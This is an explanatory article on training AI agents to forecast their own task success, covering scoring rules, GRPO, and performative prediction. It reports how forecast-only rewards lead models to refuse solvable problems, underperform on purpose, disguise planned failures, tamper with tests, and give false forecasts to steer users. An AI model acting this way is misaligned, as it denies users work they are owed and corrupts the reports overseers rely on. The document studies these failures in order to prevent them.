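# Preventing self-fulfilling predictions when AI agents forecast their own task success

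## How agents are trained to forecast their own success

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing code and running commands. Some researchers now train agents to state how likely their work is to succeed when they submit it. For example, a coding agent that receives a bug report might find the fault, write a patch (a set of changes to the code) and submit it with a stated 70% chance that it will pass a set of hidden tests. The patch is the agent's *submission*, and the 70% is its *self-forecast*. The tests then run as the *verifier*, which determines whether a submission succeeded.

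Forecasts help people decide what to do with an agent's patch. A team that receives fifty patches a day cannot read all of them closely. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe accepting submissions with a high forecast automatically and sending those with a low one to a human reviewer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, wants a forecast at every step of a long task, so that the agent can carry on, check something first or hand over to a person. An agent can also use a low forecast to tell the user that the work has probably failed, before the user relies on it.

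Without special training, agents' forecasts are poor. Kaddour and colleagues took 100 software problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark and had one copy of a model write each patch while another copy reviewed it and estimated its probability of success. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer gave an average of 73%, but only 35% of the patches passed. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. A team that accepted every patch with a forecast of 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the failing patches across the three models. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* argues that a model that reports 95% confidence but is right half the time does more harm than one that is plainly wrong, because its users have no reason to seek a second opinion.

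Part of the problem comes from how developers reward models during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual grading to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a student who always guesses scores higher on average than an equally knowledgeable student who admits doubt. Rewarding only correctness creates the same incentive, because a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution and false confidence carries no penalty.

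### Training against a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. When the score comes from an automatic check, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, introduced the name and replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function. The function gives a fixed score R, the *task reward*, if it can confirm the answer, and zero otherwise. An attempt's score is therefore R × c, where c is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

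A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. Repeated attempts at the same bug report therefore produce different patches. After the verifier scores the patches, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better-than-expected attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. This adjustment does not depend on why an attempt scored well or whether the model meant to do what it did.

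"Better than expected" needs a yardstick, and most of the experiments on self-forecasts take theirs from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The model makes several attempts at one task (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*), and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

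advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose R is 1 and one of four patches passes. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the passing patch gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing patch gets −0.58. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive line of code or a stray comment.

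Under this formula, every advantage is zero when all attempts in a group pass or all fail, so the group gives the model nothing to learn from, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. A lone success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division as a trade-off. It biases training towards questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right, but dropping it gives less weight to the rare success on a hard question, which may be worth learning from.

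### Measuring a forecast

Let q be the self-forecast, 0.7 in the example, and let p be the true probability that the submission succeeds. Before the agent starts work, p is the share of its attempts at this task that would pass. Once the patch exists, p is either 0 or 1, because the patch will either pass the tests or fail them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that a forecaster with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain at that stage, and q then expresses that uncertainty. In both cases, nobody observes p directly, and the trainer sees only q and a single outcome c.

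Forecasts are *calibrated* if, over many submissions given a 70% chance of success, about 70% succeed, so one failed patch doesn't refute a forecast of 70%. Work on calibration in language models predates agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and found that the predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but lost calibration on new ones.

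The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and average the gaps between each bin's mean forecast and its success rate, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. If an agent gave each of 100 patches a 70% chance of passing and 50 passed, the gap in that bin is 0.20. Binning methods vary between papers, so their ECE figures are only roughly comparable. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, put the same number of forecasts in each bin, while Hathidara divides the scale into ten equal widths.

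Forecasts can have a low ECE and still be useless. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks and forecasts 35% every time, its ECE is zero, but its forecasts don't help a reviewer decide which patch to open first. Something similar happened when Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the GPT-5.2-Codex forecasts. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of correction doesn't change how the forecasts rank the patches, and the ranking was poor. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

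Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would get by claiming certainty on every question and being right 63% of the time. The ECE on HotpotQA had been higher before training, at 0.53, presumably because the untrained model was wrong more often. Across six other datasets, however, calibration worsened on average, with the mean ECE rising from 0.40 to 0.46.

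### Scoring rules that reward honesty

ECE exists only for a batch of forecasts, and a training algorithm needs a score for each attempt. A *scoring rule* supplies one from q and c. The best known is the Brier score,

(q − c)²

where lower is better, so that the reward is its negative. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the patch passes and 0.49 if it fails. The logarithmic score is ln q for a success and ln(1 − q) for a failure, and here higher is better. The two differ most at the ends of the scale. A Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic score has no floor: a failure after a forecast of 99% scores −4.6, and a failure after 100% scores minus infinity.

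Both are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. They are in fact strictly proper, since every other report does worse. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra show it. Let p be fixed at 0.7. The patch passes with probability 0.7, at a cost of (1 − q)², and fails with probability 0.3, at a cost of q². The expected cost is

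0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = q² − 1.4q + 0.7 = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The squared term is zero when q is 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so 0.7 is the best report. The expected value of the logarithmic score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is also zero at q = 0.7.

Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, an agent with a 70% chance of success would have an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the agent would do best to claim it was certain to succeed.

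| Report q, when p = 0.7 | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (higher is better) | Expected plain gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **−0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | **0.30** |

The choice of rule can matter less in practice than the algebra implies. Hathidara trained a model on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks with six different forecast rewards, including the plain gap, and got AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping margins of error. But AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, so it can stay the same when a rule pushes them towards the extremes. When Hathidara trained a live agent on household tasks in a text-based environment, using rewards built on the Brier score, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 and the agent's success rate did not fall.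 Each of those rewards also contained a term that discouraged extreme or uniform forecasts, and Hathidara ran each only once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the Brier score alone.

A developer who wants good work and good forecasts can pay for both:

reward = R × c − λ(q − c)²

The weight λ sets how much the *forecast reward* counts relative to the task reward. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, sets both R and λ to 1.

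GRPO complicates this because it divides the reward by the group's spread before the model learns from it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) built a toy problem with 20 categories of yes-or-no question, each with its own true rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model on the logarithmic score. Under standard GRPO, the model forecast 0.99 wherever the true rate was above one half and 0.01 wherever it was below, with an ECE of 0.24. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who train agents to forecast news events, explain that the division shifts the value towards which training pulls the forecast. By their formula for large groups, if the true probability is 0.7 and the scores are twice as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens, that value is 0.82. In both studies, all the attempts in a group forecast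 one shared outcome, whereas a coding agent's attempts pass or fail separately, so the size of the error may differ for coding agents. Hathidara, like Ye and colleagues, subtracts the group average and leaves out the division.

Dividing by the spread has a second effect when an agent forecasts its own work. If every attempt in a group fails, the task reward alone would produce no update. With a forecast reward, the attempts still receive different rewards, and the one with the lowest q gets the highest. Dividing by the spread then cancels λ, so the forecast reward drives a full-size update in every such group, however small it is relative to R.

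The calculations above all hold p fixed while q varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stipulates that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) both start from the observation that many real forecasts violate this assumption. A weather forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, but a coding agent writes the patch whose success it forecasts. For any p, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). An honest report removes only the first term, and the second, 0.21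 in the example, depends only on p, which the agent can change.

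## Why a reward for accurate forecasts can pay for failure

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent only for the accuracy of its self-forecasts. For each patch, the agent receives −(q − c)², where q is its forecast and c is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. On a bug that the agent has a 70% chance of fixing, an honest attempt with a forecast of 70% has an expected reward of −0.21. If the agent instead submits an empty patch and forecasts 0%, the patch is sure to fail, so the forecast is exactly right and the reward is 0, the highest that the Brier score allows.

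The logarithmic score ranks the two options the same way. The honest attempt has an expected score of about −0.61, and the empty patch scores ln 1, or 0. The scoring rule keeps the forecasts honest, since the agent reports its true chance of success in both cases, but the agent scores higher by making failure certain. An avoidable failure that the forecast reward made more likely is an *induced failure*, whether or not the agent planned it. Damani and colleagues also worry that a model might give "answers certain to be wrong" to keep its calibration loss small, and their method adds a task reward large enough to prevent this.

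An agent that forecasts a 0% chance of success and fails every time gets perfect scores on calibration measures such as ECE and the Brier score, so only its success rate reveals the problem. Its forecast is also what Oesterheld and colleagues call a fixed point, because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster has made it.

### Certainty scores best, and failure is always available

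For an honest forecaster, the expected reward depends only on p:

| Chance of success p | Expected Brier reward | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores are lowest when p is one half and highest when p is 0 or 1, where the outcome is certain. For a fixed forecast of 70%, the expected Brier reward is −0.09p − 0.49(1 − p), a straight line that rises from −0.49 at p = 0 to −0.09 at p = 1. Every other forecast also has its own line, and under a proper scoring rule the honest forecast is the one whose line is highest at the current p. The expected reward for honest forecasting therefore follows the upper edge of all these lines. That edge is convex, meaning it can only bend upwards, so over any range it is highest at one of the two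 ends. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version of this argument.

The argument covers every proper scoring rule, so a developer can't solve the problem just by replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score. However, certain success and certain failure need not earn the same reward. Adding a reward for completing the task raises the total for certain success, and a large enough task reward removes the incentive to fail.

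Tan and colleagues also show that the slope of the curve equals the reward for a success minus the reward for a failure, both taken at the honest forecast. For the Brier score this slope is 2p − 1, so a better chance of success raises the agent's expected reward when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below one half. An agent that learns enough about a hard bug to improve its chances of fixing it from 20% to 40% reduces its expected reward from −0.16 to −0.24.

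Certain success and certain failure get the same reward, but the agent usually can't guarantee success. If its best effort fixes a bug 70% of the time, it can't raise that rate to 100%, but it can always lower it. Tan and colleagues describe how it could reach any lower rate exactly. To succeed 20% of the time, the agent makes a real attempt two times in seven and submits gibberish the other five. It can therefore choose any success rate p from 0 to 0.7, with an expected reward of 0 at p = 0 and −0.21 at p = 0.7.

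The agent has this incentive only because it is uncertain whether its patch will pass. If it could run the hidden tests before forecasting, it would know the result, and an honest forecast would earn 0 every time. Failing on purpose would then gain it nothing, but neither would succeeding, because the developer in this example rewards only forecasts.

### When the agent doesn't know which tasks it can solve

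Poor self-knowledge adds to the incentive to fail. Suppose an agent receives two kinds of bug in equal numbers, and can fix one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%. If it can tell them apart, it forecasts 90% or 10% and loses 0.09 per patch on average. If it can't, its best forecast is 50% for every bug, and it loses 0.25. The extra 0.16 comes from not knowing which kind of bug it has. The agent can avoid the whole 0.25 loss by failing every task and forecasting 0%.

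The agent could also avoid the 0.16 loss honestly, by learning to tell the two kinds of bug apart. The developer wants the forecast reward to teach this skill, which the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewer in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment mostly lacked. Submitting empty patches makes every task equally easy to forecast, so the agent doesn't need to judge difficulty.

A training algorithm can find this shortcut without any planning by the agent. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one bug, and the Brier score is the only reward. Three attempts each produce a patch and a forecast of 70%, and two of those patches pass. The fourth gives a forecast of 5% and ends with a request for more information, which the verifier counts as a failure.

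| Attempt | Forecast | Outcome | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 70% | Pass | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| Patch | 70% | Pass | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| Patch | 70% | Fail | −0.49 | −1.70 |
| Request for information | 5% | Fail | −0.0025 | +0.88 |

The request for information has the largest advantage, so the algorithm reinforces its tokens about twice as much as those of a working patch. If the model produces such a request by chance, training will tend to make it more common.

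### Forms of induced failure

The simplest way for an agent to induce failure is to refuse the task. It writes that it can't do the task, or that the instructions are unclear, and forecasts a failure. Training can produce this behaviour gradually, because each refusal earns more reward than the honest attempt it replaces. If the agent refuses one task in ten with a forecast of 0%, and still makes an honest attempt at the rest with a 70% chance of success, its average reward rises from −0.21 to −0.19. Some refusals are useful, because if the agent has no chance of fixing a bug, the user is better off knowing at once. A refusal is an induced failure only if the agent could have done the work and the forecast reward made it less likely to try.

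An agent can also put in less effort, for example by stopping after its first draft or skipping tests it would normally run. This raises its expected forecast reward only on tasks that it would probably fail anyway. Lowering the chance of success from 40% to 20% raises the expected Brier reward by 0.08, while lowering it from 80% to 60% reduces the reward by 0.08. A reviewer would find reduced effort harder to spot than a refusal, because the agent still submits a plausible patch and hard tasks often fail for ordinary reasons.

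Third, the agent may choose a worse method because its results are easier to predict. Suppose one method fixes 60% of bugs, but the agent can't tell in advance which ones. Another fixes only 40%, but the agent can tell exactly which ones. The better method has an expected reward of −0.24, while the worse method has a reward of 0 because the agent can forecast 100% for the bugs it will fix and 0% for the others. A developer who looked only at the forecasts would think the agent had improved, although it now fixes a third fewer bugs.

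In all these cases the agent may not know that its reward favours failure. To plan a failure, the agent has to know or guess how the developer scores it, work out that a failed submission would earn more reward, and deliberately submit one. It might then disguise the failure as a serious attempt, since an obvious refusal could lead the developer to change the reward. Planned failure would be the most worrying form, but a low success rate doesn't establish it, because training can produce the same failures without a plan.

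Forecasting success gives the agent the opposite incentive, to make sure the tests pass. After a forecast of 90%, the agent loses 0.01 if the patch passes and 0.81 if it fails, so passing scores 0.80 better than failing. If its patch doesn't work, the agent has a reason to tamper with the tests, or to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. An agent rewarded for passing already has a reason to do this, and a confident forecast adds to it. Tampering also lets the agent make success certain, so deliberate failure is no longer the only way to guarantee a perfect forecast. In a more general model, Chan finds that strictly proper scoring rules don't deter experts from manipulating the events they predict.

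### Training a model on its forecasts alone

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, saw a model stop answering questions when they rewarded only its forecasts. Their method, CoCA, has the model state its confidence before it answers, and rewards the confidence and the answer separately. To show why they train both at once, they also trained them one after the other. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, first for one epoch (a full pass through the data) on correctness, then for one epoch on the confidence reward alone.

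In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. Li and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the vectors a = (2, 1) and b = (x, −1) are parallel, and the task is to find x. The answer is −2, because b must equal −a. The model gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context and information. In the second, tan α = 2, and the task is to find (sin α + cos α)/(sin α − 3 cos α), which is −3. The model gave a confidence of 0.005 and wrote that the instruction was unclear.

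The model could probably have solved both problems easily. In the same paper, versions of it trained only on correctness solved between 81% and 86% of MATH-500, a standard set of harder problems.

The confidence reward in this experiment differs slightly from the one in the calculations above. Li and colleagues define it by comparing each forecast with the share of correct answers among all the model's attempts at that question, instead of with the outcome of a single attempt. They give their batch size as 128 × 16, which suggests 16 attempts per question. Averaging over 16 attempts removes most of the luck. With a 70% chance of success, an honest forecast would lose about 0.013 on average, instead of 0.21. The model still loses reward for not knowing which questions it can solve, so poor self-knowledge was probably the larger part of the incentive here.

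The averaging also changes the reward for a single refusal. If the model refuses once, with a forecast of 0.003, and gives the right answer in the other 15 attempts, its success rate is 94%. The refusal then gets a reward of −0.87, so training would discourage it. Forecasts near zero score well only on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. The refusals may therefore have started on hard questions and spread to easy ones, because the same parameters produce the responses to both. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

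The paper does not state which tokens the second-stage reward applied to. If the reward applied to the whole response, training strengthened the refusals directly. If it applied only to the confidence, as in CoCA, the answers could have changed only as a side effect. The paper also gives no accuracy figure after the second stage and no count of refusals, so the extent of the collapse is unclear.

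The answers might also have deteriorated even without an incentive to fail, because nothing rewarded good answers in the second stage. The forecasts might then have fallen to match them. The paper doesn't report a control run that could test this, such as one that replaced the confidence reward with a random reward for the same number of steps.

The experiment shows that a model can become useless while its forecast reward improves, but not that the model planned to fail. The model states its confidence at the very start of the response, with no written reasoning before it, and neither printed output mentions the reward.

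### Measuring how far accuracy falls

Tan and colleagues report the missing accuracy figures. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, on four datasets and with several rewards. They scored each forecast against the outcome of its own attempt, as in the calculations above. They left out GRPO's division by the group's spread, so that step can't explain their results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on three of the datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified is similar to the dataset that Damani and colleagues used.

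| Reward in training | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Logarithmic score only | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 95.3 | 31.9 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
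| Correctness + logarithmic score | 93.9 | 27.5 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 20.2 | 2.0 |

When Tan and colleagues rewarded only the forecast, the model answered almost nothing correctly on any dataset, including the fourth, the original HotpotQA. Its failure on easy BigMath problems is the most surprising result. A model with a 95% chance of success gains less than 0.05 by failing, and the slope of the Brier curve shows that it would also gain by becoming slightly more accurate. The model gave up on these problems too, which suggests that it learned to fail in general instead of weighing up each problem separately.

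The last two rows help to distinguish the effect of the incentive from simple neglect of correctness. Correct answers still earned a reward of 1 in these runs, yet accuracy on DeepMath fell almost to zero. With twice the usual weight on the Brier score, certain failure has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below one half. The model trained only on correctness solved between 39% and 53% of DeepMath problems, depending on their difficulty, so the chance of success was probably below one half for many of them.

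On HotpotQA-Modified, the same reward reduced accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, compared with training on correctness alone. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model was selectively giving wrong answers to harder questions. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The team also trained two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, on fewer datasets and report broadly similar results.

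BigMath fits this pattern less neatly. The model trained on correctness solved only 32% of the hard problems, but doubling the weight on the Brier score left that figure almost unchanged. The 32% may be an average over problems that the model nearly always solves and problems that it almost never solves, in which case failing more often would have done little to raise its reward. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will exploit the incentive.

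They also warn that a developer could miss selective failure, because a model that gives up on some questions may still become more accurate overall during training if it improves on others.

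## Performative prediction: forecasts that change their own outcome

A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank can start one, because readers who believe the prediction withdraw their money. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the probability of the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies this problem for machine-learning models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Oesterheld et al. and Chan study it for forecasters rewarded according to a scoring rule.

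In their models, the chance of success depends on the forecast, and f(q) is the probability that the agent succeeds after forecasting q. If the forecast has no influence, f(q) is the same for every q. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time after forecasting 20% and 60% of the time after forecasting 80%, then f(0.2) = 0.3 and f(0.8) = 0.6.

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct once its influence on the outcome is counted, so that f(q) = q. There can be more than one. In the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues choose an f with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper could honestly publish any of the three figures. The expected Brier reward is −0.09 at 10% and at 90%, and −0.24 at 60%. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore gives the same score to a forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe and one that means it will probably collapse.

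There may also be no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), in *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction*, describe an event, such as an outbreak, that has an 80% chance of happening if nobody intervenes and a 25% chance if somebody does. The authorities intervene whenever the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 25%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, so every forecast is wrong. This can happen only because f jumps at 50%, since a continuous f has at least one fixed point.

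An accurate forecast may not have the highest expected score. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast *performatively stable* if it has the highest expected score against the outcome probability it produces. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, which match the probabilities they produce. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score when every forecast is scored against the probability that it would itself produce.

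### A worked example

Chan uses a simple formula for the influence:

f(q) = αq + (1 − α)p

Here p is the chance of success before the forecast has any effect, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the influence. If α is below 1, the only fixed point is q = p. The expected Brier loss is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

This is the earlier formula for the expected Brier score with f(q) in place of p. The first term still measures inaccuracy and the second still measures unpredictability, but the forecast now affects both terms.

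If p is 0.4, an honest forecast of 40% loses 0.24 on average, all of it from the second term. If α is 0.25, a forecast of 35% reduces the chance of success to 38.75%. The forecast is now slightly inaccurate, which adds 0.0014 to the loss, but the outcome is a little more predictable, so the total falls to 0.2388, the lowest any report can achieve.

If α is 0.5, the expected loss simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1q, which is lowest at q = 0. The best report is therefore 0%, although the agent still succeeds 20% of the time.

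| Starting chance p | Influence α | Best report | Resulting chance of success | Loss at best report | Loss at honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.2388 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2000 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6125 | 0.2388 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.24 |

When p is 0.6, the forecaster gains by overstating its chance of success, which makes success more likely. The Brier score therefore rewards predictable outcomes, and it favours failure only when success starts out less than 50% likely. The incentive also depends heavily on α. The forecaster gains 0.04 by misreporting when α is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when α is 0.25, which noise in training could easily hide.

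An honest report is almost never the best one, because a small misreport barely reduces accuracy. Near q = p the squared error is almost flat, so moving the forecast by one percentage point reduces accuracy by at most 0.0001. The same move changes the chance of success by α percentage points, and the agent gains or loses in direct proportion to that change. Chan proves that under every strictly proper rule the forecaster can improve on q = p with a small misreport, unless p is 0, one half or 1.

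Chan's second model covers forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely, such as an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. An extreme forecast pulls the outcome's probability towards 50%. If the favourite has an 80% chance before any forecast, the fixed point is about 73%. The best report under the Brier score is about 68%, which leaves the favourite with a 76% chance. The forecaster understates its confidence because a bolder forecast would make the result harder to predict. A high forecast might similarly lower a coding agent's chance of success if it led the agent to skip its usual checks.

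### How far the best report can stray

Oesterheld and colleagues allow f to take almost any form. For every strictly proper scoring rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an f that has only that fixed point, but for which some other report has a higher expected score. They also show that if f is drawn from a broad class of random smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero.

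That theorem doesn't cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. For example, a 0% forecast submitted with an empty patch is both a fixed point and optimal.

The steepest slope of f, L, limits the error. L is the most that the chance of success can change per unit change in the forecast. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best report q and the resulting chance of success is at most L × |q − 0.5|, and therefore at most L/2. In the example with an influence of 0.25, the limit is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which equals the gap between 35% and 38.75%. With an influence of 0.5, the gap can approach 25 percentage points. For example, an agent that starts with a 49% chance of success would get its best expected score by reporting 0%, and would then succeed 24.5% of the time.

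For forecasts of success or failure, a developer who knows an upper limit on L can choose a proper scoring rule under which the forecast with the best expected score is as close as the developer likes to the resulting chance of success. Such a rule penalizes some errors far more than others. With a limit of 0.5 on L and a tolerance of 0.01 on Oesterheld and colleagues' measure of distance, their rule gives accuracy about 360 times more weight near two thirds than near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. A model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast well only where the rule penalizes errors heavily.

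With three or more possible outcomes, such as "pass", "fail" and "time out", no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible f. The tightest guaranteed bound on the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to L. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five outcomes, in which the forecast influenced the outcome probabilities through a random linear function. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

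Most coding verifiers return only a pass or a fail, so the repair could apply to them in principle. However, the repair makes the forecast accurate without making the forecaster indifferent to the outcome. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster still scores best at either the lowest or the highest. An agent that can fail whenever it chooses can make any forecast up to its best success rate come true, so the repair alone doesn't prevent it from choosing failure.

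### Changing what the forecaster is paid for

Chan proposes giving the forecaster a fixed payment instead of paying for accuracy, and auditing its report. The further the report is from p, the more likely it is to fail the audit. Since the report affects only the expected penalty, the best report is p. Adding the same audit to the Brier score helps less. With p = 0.4 and an influence of 0.25, the best report under the Brier score alone is 35%. An expected penalty of half the squared gap between report and p raises it to 37.5%. A penalty nine times as large raises it to 39.5%, and no finite penalty raises it to 40%.

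Chan doubts that the audit would work for algorithms, because it isn't clear how to impose its cost on them. Chan also points out that the audit assumes some knowledge of p. A developer could estimate a coding agent's chance of success from repeated attempts at the same bug, but the results would include any effect of the forecast, so an agent that forecast 0% and failed every time would pass the audit.

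Boeken and colleagues instead consider *conditional* forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under a stated condition. In the outbreak example, a forecaster can give two figures, 80% if nobody intervenes and 25% if somebody does. Both are correct whatever the authorities decide, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision. If we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. A coding agent's patch is such a condition, because once the patch is final, the forecast can't change whether it passes unless the agent tampers with the tests.

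Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by giving a false one. Suppose an agent forecasts the results of two repair methods and the user picks the one with the higher forecast. Method A works 50% of the time and method B 25%. If the agent is honest, the user picks A and the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the agent instead forecasts 20% for A, the user picks B, whose results are easier to predict, and the loss falls to 0.19. The user never tries A, so the false forecast is never tested. The numbers come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work. They prove that any scoring rule that gives some honest forecasts a better expected score than others, as the Brier score does, fails to reward correct forecasts in some settings.

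Their first solution is to pay the forecaster mainly for the result the user wants, with a smaller payment for accuracy. If the forecaster receives 1 for a working repair, switching the user from A to B lowers that payment by 0.25 on average. An accuracy payment that never exceeds 0.2 can't make up for the loss, so the forecaster no longer benefits from misleading the user. It then has a reason both to guide the user to the better method and to report that method's chances honestly.

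The second solution keeps the payment for accuracy but removes the part of the score that comes from luck. The developer collects n outcomes under the same forecast q, works out the share of successes s, and calculates

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

On average this equals (f(q) − q)², which measures only inaccuracy. Honest forecasts of 70% and 0% then both have an expected loss of zero, so certainty no longer improves the score. Boeken and colleagues prove that the method works with any number of outcomes for which the formula is defined. Another proposal, zero-sum scoring, needs several competing forecasters.

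The corrected score solves only part of the problem for an agent that forecasts its own work. It doesn't reward success, and an agent with poor self-knowledge still scores lower when it makes an honest attempt than when it makes failure certain. This incentive may explain why Li and colleagues' model collapsed, even though their averaged reward had already removed most of the effect of luck.

### Paying workers to predict their own actions

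In the models above, the forecaster can change the outcome only by changing its forecast. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies forecasters who also choose what to do. A company wants to know when its workers will take photographs the next day. Each worker declares her probabilities of working in the daytime and at night, and earns a reward based on her declaration and what she then does.

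The worker's preferences depend on the weather, which she doesn't yet know:

| Value to the worker | Sunny (70%) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Work at night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

If the largest possible reward is 5, her best plan is to work at night only if it rains. She declares a 90% chance of daytime work, and her plan makes that figure correct. The reward hasn't led her to act against her own preferences.

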